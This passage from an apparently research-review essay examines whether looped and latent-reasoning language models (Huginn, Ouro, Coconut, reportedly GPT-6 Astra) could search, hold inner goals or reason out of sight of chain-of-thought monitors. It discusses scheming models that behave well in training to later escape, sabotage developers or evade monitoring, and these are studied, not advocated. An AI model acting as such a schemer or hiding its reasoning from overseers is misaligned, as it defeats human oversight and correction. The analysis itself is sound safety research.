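DRC has no halting rule and always runs nine layers per move. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points.

The network apparently uses the time it spends circling to plan. At the start of a circle, its plan had an accuracy score of 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at comparable moments in other games. The plan grew by 2.0 squares per step during a circle and by 1.4 otherwise. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a low-penalty option to stay put, it used that option in place of many of the circling steps.

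A limit on the steps per output therefore doesn't limit the length of a network's calculation if the network can delay and its hidden state carries over between outputs. The same is true of a language model that feeds hidden vectors from one token to the next.

### Is the Sokoban network an inner optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations. The benefit of thinking time was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

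In their follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that parts of plans compete with each other. They also found that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state, each of which stores one number per square, record future movements. Erasing what those 59 channels had stored from earlier moves cut the success rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37.

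The plan takes shape in roughly four stages:

1. Learned filters activate squares next to the boxes and targets, which starts short path segments.
2. Other filters lengthen each segment, usually in a straight line and turning only where they cannot continue.
3. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it.
4. Where two routes leave the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

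In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that carry this suppression left both routes active. This is search by most definitions, since the model represents several candidate routes at once, eliminates dead ends and selects one route.

The 2025 paper goes further and presents the network as proof that inner optimizers with goals exist. It argues that the path activations act as a learned measure of value that differs from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the activations do not encode path length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one.

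The evidence for search is stronger than the evidence for an objective. The activations that serve as the score also make up the plan, and the goal seems to consist of filters that respond to targets. Nobody has shown a separate representation of the goal that the network could apply to a different task. To test what the network pursues, researchers would have to separate things that always occurred together in training, as in the earlier example of the agent that might be looking for doors or for red things.

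Existing tests of generalisation mostly change the size or layout of the puzzle. Bush and colleagues found that the agent's plans adapted to additional boxes and to walls that appeared or disappeared during play. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage with probes so that it could play on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones it was trained on. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. In zigzag corridors, it solved boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on anything larger, however long it could think. In 2025 they made the path-lengthening filters 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level. These results show that the planning method transfers to some extent, but all of the tests kept the same goal.

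The Sokoban agents also learned from reward rather than prediction, so their training favoured actions according to their consequences. Defenders of goal agnosticism say that training on text does not do this. The studies establish that a small network can learn a search that nobody programmed. Recurrence may not be necessary, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with an ordinary feedforward network.

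### Networks trained on correct answers

Supervised training is closer to predicting text, because the network learns to match given answers. In 2021 and 2022, Schwarzschild, Bansal and colleagues reported that recurrent networks trained on small mazes could solve larger ones by running for more iterations, which suggested that the networks had learned a general method. Taufeeque and colleagues write that Knutson and colleagues disputed this in 2024, arguing that such networks generalise poorly and do not implement correct algorithms.

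In *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), a network with 10 million parameters takes a picture of a 39 × 39 maze as input and runs for 50 internal steps, predicting a complete route at each one. It got the whole route right in 61.6 percent of new mazes, compared with 37.4 percent for an earlier design, though the best of its training runs reached 90.7 percent. A network that outputs a full route at every step is well suited to refinement, but accuracy scores can't show whether it also compares routes internally.

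The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle solver from 2025, combines two recurrent modules that update at different rates. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces both with one small network that repeatedly revises a hidden state and its current answer. This simpler design also works on hard puzzles, so the two-speed hierarchy is probably not essential. Larger networks don't explain the scores either, since Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that these specialised models get worse, or fail completely, when enlarged.

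The Attractor Model improved with size. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it solved 91.4 percent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and 93.1 percent of a set of hard mazes. The model is designed to refine its answer. A network of this kind could still perform a search within its steps, but the scores give no evidence that it does.

Park and Rusch also tested the swings in a looped network's state that can keep it running after it has found its answer. They removed the swings once from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and a related network when each was near a solution, then let both continue with the rest of their state unchanged. Both networks settled sooner, by about as much as the theory predicted, and the related network's answer stayed the same. Counting steps can therefore overstate how long a network spends working on a puzzle.

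### A small network that learned to search

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that training on answers alone can produce a search. Its logic puzzles, like Coconut's, give a starting point and ask which of two candidates can be reached from it through a chain of links ("A is B"). Cheng and Zhang trained four-layer networks from scratch on chains of three to six links, then tested them on chains of seven to twelve.

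Two of the networks reasoned in six hidden vectors, as Coconut does. Their training data contained only puzzles and final answers. One of them had to answer from the six vectors alone, without access to the question. These two networks did best on the long chains. A network trained to write out every step did worst, although it did well on short ones. It often chose its first step by counting how many links led into and out of each option, a cue that happened to work in training.

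To see what the hidden vectors contained, Cheng and Zhang made a twin of each puzzle, swapping the destinations of two links at a certain distance from the start so that the other candidate became correct. They then put one hidden vector from the twin's run into the run on the original puzzle and let the network finish. If the network follows links outward from the start, a change near the start should affect the early vectors and a distant change only the later ones. They found this pattern clearly in the network that had to answer from its hidden vectors, less clearly in the other latent network, and not at all in one that used pause tokens.

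Eight of the network's twenty components were enough to carry out the method. One attention head looks up links, a feedforward layer updates the set of points reached so far, and other heads compare that set with the two candidates. On new long puzzles, a network with only those eight components gave the same answer as the full network 90.9 percent of the time. A network without them matched the full network's answer 52.7 percent of the time, which is about chance.

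This passes the test for search, though the search is simple. The network seems to search outward from the start and check at the end which candidate it has reached, with no sign that it estimates which branches are promising. It has also learned only one kind of puzzle, using a hidden vector of 256 numbers.

### Loops in language models

Huginn and Ouro were trained to predict text, so they are more relevant to the fixed-compute argument than any model trained to solve puzzles. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the hidden states of four looped models through up to 128 loops. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops soon settled into a cycle, while Ouro's kept drifting. In the cycle, each layer produced nearly the same vector on every pass, but the vectors differed between layers.

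Settling is poor evidence of reasoning, because a network's design alone can cause it. Blayney and colleagues found it in untrained networks with random weights, as long as the network received the input again on every pass and used a suitable kind of normalisation.

On some tokens, such as the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, Huginn's state circles instead of settling. On others, it drifts steadily in one direction. The circles could be part of an arithmetic procedure, and the drift could help the model count its loops, but both ideas are guesses based on the shape of the state's path. Blayney and colleagues also find that the great majority of tokens reach a fixed point.

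*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) measured how early the top prediction for each token settles in such models. In Ouro, Parcae and a looped version of OLMo, it settled in the first loop for 76 to 89 percent of the tokens in the models' answers. Most of the change in the probabilities came after that, as the gap between the top two tokens widened. Huginn was slower, with a third of its tokens settled after one loop and 90 percent after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

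The top prediction changed almost as often on easy mathematics problems as on hard ones, with a difference of less than 0.08 changes per token between the easiest and hardest levels. Huginn's predictions did change more often on sums with longer numbers, from 1.3 times per token for one-digit numbers to 1.7 for three-digit ones. These are averages over whole answers, in which many tokens are easy, so a few tokens could need much more work without raising the average much.

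Later loops can also make predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt, where the right answer is known. On most datasets, the versions of Ouro trained for reasoning did best at the first or second loop and then became less accurate and more overconfident. Only Huginn improved steadily, so even refinement does not describe all looped language models.

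### Decoding Huginn one loop at a time

Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, so its final layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) uses this to record what Huginn would have answered after each of 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions. When asked how scientists classify starfish, Huginn first spread its probability over all the options, then favoured "fish" and finally changed to "echinoderm".

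Huginn made a switch like this in 32 percent of cases. In 72 percent of the switches, it switched away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Its answer settled sooner when the wrong options were absurd. When none of the options was right, its output stayed uncertain through all 30 loops.

Cui and Ye conclude that the model searches, tentatively commits and corrects itself, but their experiment can't distinguish search from gradual refinement because they changed the questions without editing any hidden states. A network that only gathers evidence bit by bit would behave in much the same way. It would start with no clear preference, then favour the option with the strongest association and sometimes switch as more evidence came in. A model can also give four options equal probability without examining each of them.

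Some of their numbers also look stronger than they are. The exploration phase was 54 percent longer with plausible options than with absurd ones, so absurd options shortened it by about 35 percent, not the 54 percent reported in the abstract. Only 52 percent of the switches ended on the right answer. Accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a switch, but those cases may involve different kinds of questions.

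Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn's arithmetic. A model that works out 2 × 3 + 1 in steps should favour 6 in the early loops and 7 later. In 67 problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the rankings from the start, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The two changed places at around the sixth loop in most examples, and Lu and colleagues do not explain why.

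They also told Huginn to answer grade-school word problems without writing any working. It solved 3.1 percent with four loops and 4.9 percent with 32, with no further gain up to 256. With written working, it solved between 25 and 38 percent, depending on how strictly they marked the answers. If Huginn reasons step by step in its loops, that reasoning is much less effective than its written working.

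### Readable states are not explanations

How readable a hidden state is depends on where in the loop researchers take it and how they decode it. When Lu and colleagues decoded the output of the last layer in Huginn's loop directly, they got "unity" and "friendships". When they passed the same output through Huginn's final layers before decoding it, they got digits such as 6, 5 and 1. For the first layer in the loop, decoding directly gave mostly numbers, while using the final layers gave general words such as "answer".

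A looped model's state is easiest to read at the end of a loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that Ouro's state after the third loop already gave the final top word for 92 percent of tokens. When Ouro starts a new loop, an intermediate idea from the previous one disappears from the state, and the new loop has to derive it again. In Huginn, by contrast, an idea that appears in the second or third loop stays readable through the last of the sixteen loops, because the input re-enters on each pass. An overseer who read Ouro's state only at the end of each loop would see a series of provisional answers and could miss how each loop reached them.

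Clear signs of search can also mislead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found that the signs of Coconut searching several paths in parallel were just as strong in the pause-token control. The pattern reversed in a version that kept the recurrence but shuffled some of the training stages.

In arithmetic, too, readable hidden states were not always useful. The pause-token model's states contained correct intermediate results more often than those of CODI, another model that reasons in hidden vectors, but it solved 26.4 percent of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8. Removing the hidden thoughts lowered CODI's score from 41.8 to 25.6 percent and Coconut's from 35.7 to 7.7. In the version of Coconut with shuffled training stages, removing them raised the score from 30.8 to 39.1 percent.

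### A reward signal in the hidden states?

A model that represented how well its reasoning was going might use that as an objective. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, describe Huginn as encoding reward signals in its latent thoughts. They got different answers to the same problem by starting the model from different random states, then trained a classifier to predict from the hidden states whether each answer was correct. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored close to 1 on simple mathematics problems and about 0.8 on programming.

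But the reward comes from the researchers, who supplied the labels, trained the classifier and wrote the procedure that uses it to choose among Huginn's attempts. Their results show that right and wrong answers leave different traces, which is useful for catching errors. They don't show that Huginn itself uses those traces for selection or anything else. Du and colleagues found similar signals in ordinary language models, so the loop does not cause them.

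Such a signal can also be available from the text alone. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on a looped model's hidden states predicted correctness with a score of 0.758 on the same scale, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. A separate language model that read only the text did about as well as the probe when comparing different questions.

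### A verdict by grade

| Grade | Small networks trained on one task | Looped language models |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Well supported | Clear in Huginn, brief or harmful in several others |
| Search | Shown by interventions in Sokoban agents and one graph-puzzle network | Suggested by Huginn's changes of answer, but not tested by editing its states |
| Goal-directed choice | Partial evidence in Sokoban, with no test of a changed goal | No evidence |

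All the strong evidence for search in recurrent networks comes from small, narrow models. Leela's look-ahead shows that a larger network trained on prediction can learn something similar without recurrence, though its training targets came from an external search. Huginn's weak results don't offer much reassurance about later models, because it solves fewer than one in twenty grade-school problems without written working, and a model that limited would be a poor place to look for hidden planning.

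The work on Huginn and Ouro lacks the experiment that settled this question in Sokoban. Researchers would need to find a candidate answer or plan in the state after one loop, replace it with another and see whether later loops build on the replacement. Huginn is well suited to this because its final layers can decode the state after every loop.

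## Whether training on prediction still rules out inner goals

porby's main argument for goal agnosticism is that training would remove any goal that made predictions worse. Extra loops or hidden thoughts don't obviously weaken this argument, since training scores the output in the same way however the network arrived at it. But the argument has limits of its own, and some of them depend on how much the network can compute between one scored output and the next.

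### A score for every token

Pretraining scores each prediction immediately against the real next token in the text. In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby contrasts this with traditional reinforcement learning, where an agent may take many actions before it gets any reward. Such an agent has to learn to take intermediate actions that lead to reward only later, a tendency porby calls instrumentality. Many different goals may fit the few rewards it receives, whereas a predictor gets trillions of separate corrections, which leave far fewer goals compatible with its training.

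The training text also stays the same whatever the model predicts. Suppose a model gives extra probability to a word that would make the rest of a story easier to predict. The next token is still the one the author wrote, so the model predicts it less accurately and the rest of the story gets no easier to predict. This protection disappears if the model learns from its own output. porby describes a model that gets high rewards for predicting text it generated itself, and collapses into repeating one phrase.

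### What a biased prediction costs

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the true probabilities are *p* and the model's are *q*, the average loss is

− sum over all tokens of *p* × log *q* = entropy(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The entropy doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

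Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. A model that predicts these probabilities has an average loss of 0.611. If the model had a goal that saying "yes" would help achieve, it might raise the probability of "yes" to 80 percent, which would increase its loss to 0.639. Gradient descent would then push the probability back down.

porby gives the example of a predictor trained on games of both chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces leaks into its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training weakens the leak. Adding more games, writers and computer programs to the training data leaves fewer preferences that would fit all of them.

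The mathematics supports this argument more strongly for large biases than for small ones. Raising the probability of "yes" from 70 to 71 percent adds only 0.0002 to the loss, less than a hundredth of what raising it to 80 percent adds, because the added loss grows roughly with the square of the bias. porby asks how much bias a dangerous agent would need, and suggests an experiment in which one network pursues a goal while trying to fool another that looks for bias. The loss also directly penalizes bias only on texts like those in training. porby admits that a misaligned inner optimizer could in principle predict well on those texts and behave differently elsewhere, but expects predictors to produce mostly nonsense on unfamiliar texts.

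*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, also by porby, avoids these gaps by considering an idealised predictor whose probabilities have no systematic errors. Such a predictor cannot act on a goal, because doing so would bias some of its predictions. This follows almost directly from the definition, so what matters in practice is how close real training comes to the ideal. The idealisation also excludes self-fulfilling predictions, where any of several answers would come true if the model gave it.

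Developers usually move their models away from this ideal before releasing them. porby cites OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate on a set of exam questions. An argument from perfect calibration therefore doesn't apply directly to the finished model, though the loss of accuracy isn't evidence of a goal.

### A whole agent inside one step

porby expects goal agnosticism to hold across many architectures, including recurrent networks trained to predict sequences. In one thought experiment, the predictor is a black box with fixed inputs, outputs and loss, and we replace the transformer inside it with something else. porby thinks the replacement would probably make no difference, even if the box contained parts trained by reinforcement learning, but has no proof. The thought experiment also assumes that the box keeps no internal state between runs, so models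 that return hidden vectors fall outside it.

porby's own main doubt is that training might lead a very strong predictor to simulate a whole deceptive agent within one step. Much of the training text comes from people with goals, some of whom lie. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, including internal motives. A simulated agent might then realise where it was and choose its words to serve its own ends.

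porby's best reply is that the people who wrote the training text were not inside a predictor. An agent that knows it is inside one predicts them well only if it writes exactly what they would have written. Any other choice raises the loss, so further training should correct it wherever there is enough data. This is the bias argument again, and it has the same gap. An agent that imitates people perfectly on familiar texts, and acts on its knowledge only on unfamiliar ones, pays no penalty in training.

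The other reply is to keep each step too small to hold a whole agent. porby relies on a similar idea elsewhere, in an example where a predictor simulates an entire world for every token and a hero in that world spends years on a quest for the right probabilities. porby thinks such a predictor would have room for all sorts of goals, whereas an ordinary language model has little room between input and output.

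The argument from training therefore relies partly on limited computation. The fixed-compute argument in turn depends on the model having no goals, because a model with goals might write misleading reasoning. A design that removes the limit on computation weakens both arguments.

Extra space for computation isn't enough to produce a misaligned inner optimizer, though. On porby's account, the optimizer would also have to acquire the wrong goal early, keep it and already be capable enough to hide it. Gradient descent would have to reach this arrangement by small steps, and the arrangement would have to predict better than simpler alternatives. Longer computation doesn't obviously make any of that easier. Both sides are reasoning about models that nobody has built, so neither has direct evidence on this point.

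### Hidden states that serve later tokens

Training scores each of a predictor's outputs immediately, but the hidden states behind an output can also shape later predictions. The prediction at the fiftieth token depends, through attention, on hidden states at the tenth, so when training corrects an error at the fiftieth, it also changes how the model processes the tenth.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways in which early states can help later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it may be useful later. In what they call leaving breadcrumbs, whatever helps now also happens to help later. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" transformers, in which errors at later tokens could not change how the network processed earlier ones. A myopic network can still read its earlier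 states, but training never shapes those states for later use.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the network gets a random number *x* and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is *x*. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Computing all ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives.

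Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, so that about 90 percent of the sines were never needed. The ordinary network's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

On ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found much less preparation. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so training early states for later use accounted for only about 6 percent of the benefit of context. In experiments with the Pythia models, however, pre-caching mattered more as models grew, and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

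Later work found specific cases of planning in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if it internally represented a future word, and that representation caused the model to write the word and shaped the text before it. For example, models that planned to write "accountant" wrote "an" before it instead of "a". This ability grew with model size. When completing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

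How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the hidden states before an output contain about later tokens. The amount fell steadily with distance on text from an artificial grammar but stayed high on long path-finding problems.

This evidence doesn't contradict the bias argument, because "an" is the accurate prediction if the next noun will probably be "accountant". But it shows that training on prediction can produce internal preparation and some planning. Calibration would exclude only plans that make the predictions less accurate, and only where training tests those predictions.

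### Latent steps without a true answer

Coconut is an extreme case of preparation because its continuous thoughts have no targets of their own. Hao and colleagues explain that the loss doesn't encourage a thought to represent the written step it replaced. In Wu and colleagues' terms, a thought is trained only for pre-caching, and myopic training would give it no training signal.

Training normally scores a 48-layer transformer after every 48 layers of computation. If the model had 1,000 hidden thoughts before its answer, the next score would come after about 48,000 layers. Training would still score the answer just as densely, but many different hidden processes could produce the same answer, and the loss would be the same for all of them.

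Looped models are often trained more like ordinary models. Ouro's loss, like PonderNet's, scores the prediction after every loop. Huginn's training stops after a random number of loops, so almost any loop may have to provide the final prediction. The constraint still applies only to what the output layers read from the state, not to what the rest of the state holds.

A defender of goal agnosticism can reply that the middle layers of an ordinary transformer were never trained against true answers either. Gradient descent still adjusts every weight according to its effect on the predictions, and any computation devoted to another purpose leaves less capacity for prediction. This is a good reply for a small model with little spare capacity, but it weakens as the number of hidden steps grows, because a model with thousands of steps may predict almost as well if it uses a few for something else.

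### Rewarding hidden steps for the final result

Reinforcement learning on final answers removes the dense scoring even for outputs. The developer has the model try a problem several times and makes the better attempts more likely. The reward may be a single number for thousands of steps. Working out which steps contributed to the reward is called credit assignment, and *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (2026) lists several recent methods for doing this with hidden reasoning.

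The usual method can't be applied directly to a design like Coconut. It changes the weights in proportion to

advantage × gradient of log probability(action)

where the advantage is how much better an attempt did than the others on the same problem. A sampled word has a probability that training can raise or lower. As *SLPO* (2026) points out, a hidden vector passed straight back into the network does not.

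*Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using blended words with random noise, so that the model produces different thoughts on different attempts. However, a wrong answer can follow from a bad thought or from a good thought that the model turned into a bad answer. *LaDi-RL* (2026) describes the same problem in another design, where a low reward doesn't show which of the two happened in the model's hidden reasoning and answer.

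Zhao and colleagues therefore freeze the model's state after each thought and sample several answers from it. If one thought leads to three right answers out of four and another to only one, the first gets more credit. With two thoughts per problem, sampling four answers per thought instead of one raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 82.3 to 84.5 percent. The method measures whether a thought helps produce rewarded answers, without checking what it represents.

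In a looped model, the output is still a word, so the usual method works, but it directly rewards only the last loop. According to Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, Ouro's developers gained little from reinforcement learning for this reason. The alternative they propose, called RLTT, decodes a prediction after each loop and replaces the single log probability with a weighted sum:

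advantage × sum over loops *t* of *w*ₜ × gradient of log probabilityₜ(token)

The weights *w*ₜ add up to one and come from Ouro's exit gate. On MATH-500, the 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 75.6 percent before this training, 79.0 after the standard method and 86.0 after RLTT. Although the training problems were all mathematics, its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose to 38.4 percent, compared with 19.7 under the standard method. Its answers also became shorter, even though the training didn't reward brevity.

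RLTT gives every loop a target, but the target is now a token from a successful attempt, which may not be the most likely continuation of a human text. Williams and Tureci also penalize the model for drifting from the original model's predictions, but this penalty compares only the last loop's probabilities. LSRL, an earlier method they describe, comes closer to supervising the process because it decodes Huginn's intermediate states into text and has another language model grade them.

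Outcome rewards remove much of the support for porby's argument. A model trained on them no longer does best by reporting true probabilities, so a bias towards some result isn't necessarily an error. porby's most plausible route to a misaligned inner optimizer starts with a part of the model whose local training resembles sparse reinforcement learning. Developers who train the hidden steps on outcome rewards apply that kind of training on purpose.

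The problem isn't unique to hidden reasoning, since developers train ordinary reasoning models on outcomes too. But those models write their intermediate steps in words, which people can at least try to read. The experiments show that outcome rewards can shape hidden steps and improve answers. None of them looked for a goal about the outside world, which is very different from a reward for correct mathematics. It remains a conjecture that such training would also produce goals, though a more serious one for models trained to act over long periods than for models trained on mathematics problems.

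porby prefers to leave the prediction loss in place and label the training examples, for instance as "good" or "bad". Users can then ask for a continuation of the "good" kind. This keeps the dense score on outputs, but it wouldn't give hidden thoughts a true answer.

### Compression, memory and time

Even if prediction leaves room for an inner optimizer, training may favour other algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this in terms of two possible biases in training, one towards programs with short descriptions and one towards programs that run quickly.

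A preference for short descriptions favours search. Their example is a network that has to output a path through a long, complicated maze. Storing every turn takes a lot of information, but a general method for finding paths is short. Training might therefore find a method that solves any maze, even if it only ever used one maze. A preference for speed has the opposite effect, because a stored path is quicker to use than a search. They conjecture that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be an inner optimizer, but label this speculative.

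Looped transformers shift both pressures toward search. Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing as one source of a bias toward simplicity, and a looped block reuses the same weights on every pass. Hidden vectors carried between tokens also provide the kind of memory that they expect to favour inner optimizers.

Their paper offers theoretical reasons but no experiments. The later results on Sokoban agents are consistent with what it says about search, though they also suggest that search doesn't require recurrence. Training must also be able to reach a search algorithm gradually. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a half-built optimizer may not help, in which case gradient descent would not push toward completing it.

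### Is scheming too slow?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith applies the question of speed to models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, check whether the time has come to escape or take over, and perhaps find ways to sabotage its developers' work without getting caught. An honest model can use that computation for its task. But a schemer's goal can be simpler, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well in training.

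Carlsmith compares the two effects with rough numbers. Suppose a network can perform 10,000 serial steps per input and needs ten of them to decide to behave well. Scheming then uses 0.1 percent of its serial computation. A simpler goal might save a millionth (0.0001 percent) of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that the loss of speed probably matters more, but calls the calculation hazy and says it's unclear how it applies to recurrent models or models with memory.

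We can extend the calculation to looped models. If the schemer decides once per token, its ten steps take up a smaller share of the total when more loops are available.

| Loops per token | Serial steps available | Share used by ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 40,000 | 0.025% |
| 32 | 320,000 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.0001% |

At a thousand loops, the percentage of extra computation equals Carlsmith's figure for the percentage of parameters saved. If the model also has fewer weights, the same saving is a larger percentage of them. A hidden state that persists between tokens could reduce the extra computation further, because the model could decide once and store the conclusion. This doesn't establish that training would favour schemers. Nobody knows how to weigh a percentage of computation against a percentage of parameters, and Carlsmith thinks both differences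 may be too small to affect training.

A model that uses a loop for scheming gives up little or no accuracy unless that loop would otherwise have improved its predictions. In Ouro, the top prediction for most tokens settles in the first of four loops, so later loops may have capacity to spare, though no one has found scheming there.

Defenders of the speed argument can reply that deciding to scheme takes relatively little reasoning. Carlsmith expects that checking for a safe moment to act would take much more, especially if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. The model would also have to repeat the check as its situation changed. A few extra loops might not provide enough computation for that. Carlsmith also mentions an argument that doesn't depend on computation. The argument is that a model with tastes directly suited to its task may outperform one that does the task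 only as a means to something else. Carlsmith finds this speculative and gives it little weight.

### Would a ponder cost help?

Penalizing each additional step would restore some of the pressure against slow algorithms. If every loop adds 0.001 to the loss, a habit that takes ten extra loops on every token adds 0.01 per token. That is more than 40 times the loss added by moving "yes" from 70 to 71 percent in the earlier example, so the training pressure to remove the habit is much stronger.

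The penalty on extra loops is less effective against reasoning that doesn't need them. Each loop contains many elementary steps, so Carlsmith's ten-step decision could fit inside a loop that the model runs anyway, or run in parallel with useful work. Reasoning that occurs rarely would also avoid most of the penalty.

The training of current looped language models mostly doesn't apply even this much pressure. Ouro's training penalises stopping early as well as stopping late, and Huginn's doesn't penalise loops at all. Developers could add a penalty, but if the extra loops improve answers, it would reduce performance somewhat.

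Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty can also backfire, because it may make inner optimizers rarer but more likely to pursue the wrong goal when they do arise. Pursuing a simple stand-in for the training objective is faster than working out what serves the objective itself. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a direct dislike of pain. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to reason that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A model trained with a strong ponder cost might likewise learn to pursue something that was only correlated with good predictions in training.

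## The claim that hard reasoning must be written out, tested on GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group of about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, published a case for monitoring what models write as they reason. They give two reasons to expect misbehaviour to show up in a chain of thought. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to (propensity), and on a hard enough task they can't reach the answer without writing (necessity). Necessity looked more reliable because it follows from the architecture, whereas training can change a propensity, and a model might suppress it on learning that someone is reading.

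The necessity claim is that in a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the written text at some point. A safety argument also requires that dangerous behaviour take that many steps and that people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues think long reasoning is likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company, but they call it an open question whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. They expect the text to be understandable by default, because pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

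The claim also assumes an ordinary transformer, in which text is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. A looped transformer has another route, but the conclusion can still hold because a cap on the number of loops limits how much serial reasoning the model can do without writing it out. The conclusion fails if hidden vectors return to the first layer at the next token, or if loops share a cache in a way that lets the chain of unwritten reasoning grow with the text. Korbak and colleagues listed new architectures among the threats to monitoring, citing Coconut and Huginn. They suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design that people can't monitor, and explain the decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

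When a model has to write out its reasoning depends on its training as well as its architecture. Korbak and colleagues warned that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models learned to do more in their activations, which can happen without adding layers. GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility of both an architectural change and this kind of learning.

### Reports and statements about Astra's design

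On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* *The Information* also wrote that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

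According to TNW (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, answered on X the next day. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitorability was getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. As Hashim points out, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI referred further questions to the post. Tomek Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI since the 2025 paper, implied that no leading lab had yet trained a large recurrent language model, so either Astra has no loops or Korbak doesn't count a few loops as recurrence.

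*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) goes further than the evidence by treating looping in Astra as a fact. It also says that a looped transformer produces no readable text except its final answer. That isn't true of looped models in general, since Huginn and Ouro can both write out their reasoning. OpenAI also read Astra's written reasoning in its own tests.

OpenAI's documents don't settle whether Astra is looped. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, doesn't mention layers or loops. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days later, gives no architectural details either, although Kahn reports that Pachocki had promised to share more. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* cites only the sentence about GPT-4 when it discusses Astra's design. Raschka considers looping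 highly likely, but notes that the sentence would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

GPT-4's depth is secret, but if it had 100 layers, for example, Astra could be a stack of 200 layers, a stack of 100 run twice or a stack of 50 run four times. Ordinary scaling could have produced a 200-layer model. At the rate the Redwood researchers projected for standard transformers, depth doubles in about three and a half years, roughly the time between GPT-4 and Astra.

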